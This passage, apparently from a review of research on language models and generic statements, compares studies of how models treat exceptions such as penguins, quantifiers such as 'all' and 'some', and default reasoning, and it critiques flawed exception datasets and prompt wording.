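Exceptions significantly lowered agreement in every model on both datasets. On the abstract statements, agreement fell to zero for Llama 2, Mixtral, Starling and WizardLM. Supporting cases also significantly lowered agreement in every model, though usually by less. On the abstract statements, Mistral, OpenHermes and WizardLM stayed above 90% after a supporting case, while Mixtral fell below 10%. Irrelevant sentences lowered agreement to below 50% for four models on the everyday generics and to below 20% for five on the abstract ones, and only OpenHermes stayed above 85% on both.

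Leidinger and colleagues interpret the drop after exceptions as similar to human nonmonotonic reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with their own introduction, which explains that people keep believing "birds fly" when they learn about penguins, whereas a classical reasoner would reject it. By that definition, the drop matches classical reasoning. A nonmonotonic reasoner who learns that Tweety is a penguin should withdraw the conclusion "Tweety can fly" but still accept "birds fly".

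The drop may not reflect either kind of reasoning. When agreement starts at 100%, it can only fall, so any difference in the prompt that changes some borderline answers will look like a loss of belief. The researchers also tested generics that the models had initially rejected, where agreement could only rise. It rose after supporting cases, but also after exceptions and irrelevant sentences, particularly for Llama 2 and WizardLM. An exception is no reason to accept a generic, so at least some of these changes must have another cause.

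Comparing exceptions with irrelevant sentences is therefore more informative than comparing them with the starting point. By that comparison, OpenHermes gives the clearest evidence of responding to exceptions. It kept agreeing with "birds have property P" after any supporting or irrelevant sentence but stopped after an exception. That response is easier to defend for an unknown property than for flying, because the only evidence about property P is an eagle that lacks it.

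### Images and invented properties

*VISaGE*, which Stella Frank and Emily Allaway presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP in 2025, extended the study of generics and exceptions to images. A photograph can show an exception, such as a dog with three legs, without describing it in words.

Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, also used images, but to compare generics with quantified sentences. They adapted a 2002 experiment by Susan Gelman and colleagues with adults and four-year-old children. They gave a model a picture of a bear and asked, for example, whether this bear has the T9 hormone, given that all bears have it. Other versions used "bears" or "some bears". People are most willing to extend the property to the new bear after "all bears", less willing after "bears" and least willing after "some bears". The researchers looked for this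 order in the model's answers rather than for a single right answer to each question.

Before the main experiment, ten models had to pass two preliminary tests. One checked whether they could recognize the object in a picture and rule out similar ones. The other checked whether they understood "all" and "some", for instance by asking whether all the blocks on a table were red. Many models answered no even when every block was red. Only the Qwen3-VL models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters were nearly perfect on the second test.

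The main experiment tested these two models on 50 living and 50 non-living kinds and ten invented properties. It used 60,000 questions with pictures and 12,000 without. The questions without pictures asked about "my bear" instead. The researchers measured the probability of "yes" relative to "no". Both models showed the same order as humans, with and without pictures.

Padmanabhan and colleagues also examined the larger model's hidden states. In the middle layers, sentences with "every" were close to those with "all", and "a bear is daxable" was close to "bears are daxable", so the model was not just grouping sentences by shared words. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that these patterns cause the model's answers.

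This is good evidence that a model can treat a generic as weaker than "all", which the earlier tests of overgeneralization had put in doubt. Because the properties were invented, the models couldn't rely on remembered facts. But the researchers selected models that already understood "all" and "some", so the result may not hold for the other eight models. The experiment also included no exceptions, so it can't show whether the selected models would handle exceptions such as penguins correctly.

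### Default reasoning and newer models

In 2025 Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models on patterns of default reasoning and compared the answers with expert judgments. On the 15 least controversial patterns, Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered scores by an average of 11 percentage points among models that had scored above 75% without it. The models were much worse at separating default reasoning from deduction. In about 75% of cases, they said that "Chuck is cute" follows deductively from "cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat", which is wrong, and they said so about as often when the first premise was "all cats are cute", which does make the deduction valid.

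Both Allaway and colleagues and Leidinger and colleagues tested models from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Abassy and colleagues included two models from 2026 but asked about generics on their own, so their results can't show whether a 2026 model still accepts "birds fly" after reading about penguins. They also cite a 2026 study by Peters and colleagues, which found that language models rate scientific generics as more generalizable and more credible than people do. This suggests that models still interpret generics too broadly, although the study didn't test exceptions.

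### How faulty exceptions distort the scores

A test can penalize a correct answer if the dataset contains a false exception. Suppose a dataset pairs "insects have six legs" with the false exception "beetles don't have six legs". An accurate model would accept "all insects have six legs" and reject the claim about beetles. In the yes-or-no test, Allaway and colleagues would have attributed these answers to a possible lack of knowledge about the exception. In the blank-filling test, they would have counted "all" as overgeneralization.

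It isn't clear how common such errors are in the animal data. The high acceptance rate for default exceptions in the 2024 set came from everyday generics in Gen-A-tomic. When annotators judged 221 default exceptions for animal generics, they agreed only 66% of the time, with a kappa of 0.08. These figures imply that annotators gave the same answer in about three quarters of their judgments. If that answer was "valid", they rejected the exception in about a quarter. The model tests used each generic's highest-ranked exceptions, which may be better than the ones in this sample.

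Some exceptions are true but make poor tests. Many of the highest-ranked default exceptions for animal generics describe a temporary circumstance, such as a broken wing. Someone who says all falcons can fly probably isn't thinking of injured ones, and would agree that a falcon with a broken wing can't fly. Strictly speaking, these two answers conflict, so a model that gives both counts as overgeneralizing. This is a much milder error than accepting "all ducks lay eggs", which ignores every male duck. Separate scores for exceptional subtypes and temporary circumstances would show how much of the 25% comes from each.

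For their everyday generics, Leidinger and colleagues kept only items that people had judged valid, which should have removed many of the errors in the 2023 set. However, the exceptions in that set often name another property instead of a member that lacks the original one. For example, the data include the generic "Hoes are used to plow fields or clear snow" and the exemplar "Hoes can be used to cut grass", which gives no reason to reject the generic. The test on everyday generics is therefore weak evidence of how models respond to members that lack the property, such as penguins, which don't fly. But it does make a switch to "no" harder to justify, because the added sentence often doesn't conflict with the generic.

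### How the wording of prompts distorts the scores

The wording of a prompt can change the result. When Allaway and colleagues added an exception to the blank-filling test, they also added the generic and the words "However" and "Therefore". A change in the answers could come from the exception, from the longer prompt or from seeing the generic twice. Putting an irrelevant sentence in the exception's place would have helped separate these causes. The researchers used only one prompt for inheritance, and they warn that different prompts might change the size of the effects. A single prompt is less of a problem for their aim, which was to find out whether models overgeneralize at all.

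Repeating a question can also suggest that the first answer was wrong, so Leidinger and colleagues ran a version without the earlier question and its "yes". Agreement still fell after exceptions, supporting cases and irrelevant sentences, which means repetition can't be the whole explanation. Asking the models to think step by step didn't solve the problem either. With that instruction, Llama 2 and Zephyr agreed with fewer than 10% of the everyday generics after an irrelevant sentence.

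Kirkpatrick and Sterken measured the effect of wording more directly, using a problem about whether a heavy block is on a table when another heavy block is an exception. Results correlated at about 0.99 after small changes, such as replacing "conclude" with "deduce". Other rewordings lowered the correlation to around 0.5, and the results from one version did not correlate with the others. A model's score on a single wording is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle the same exception in ordinary use.
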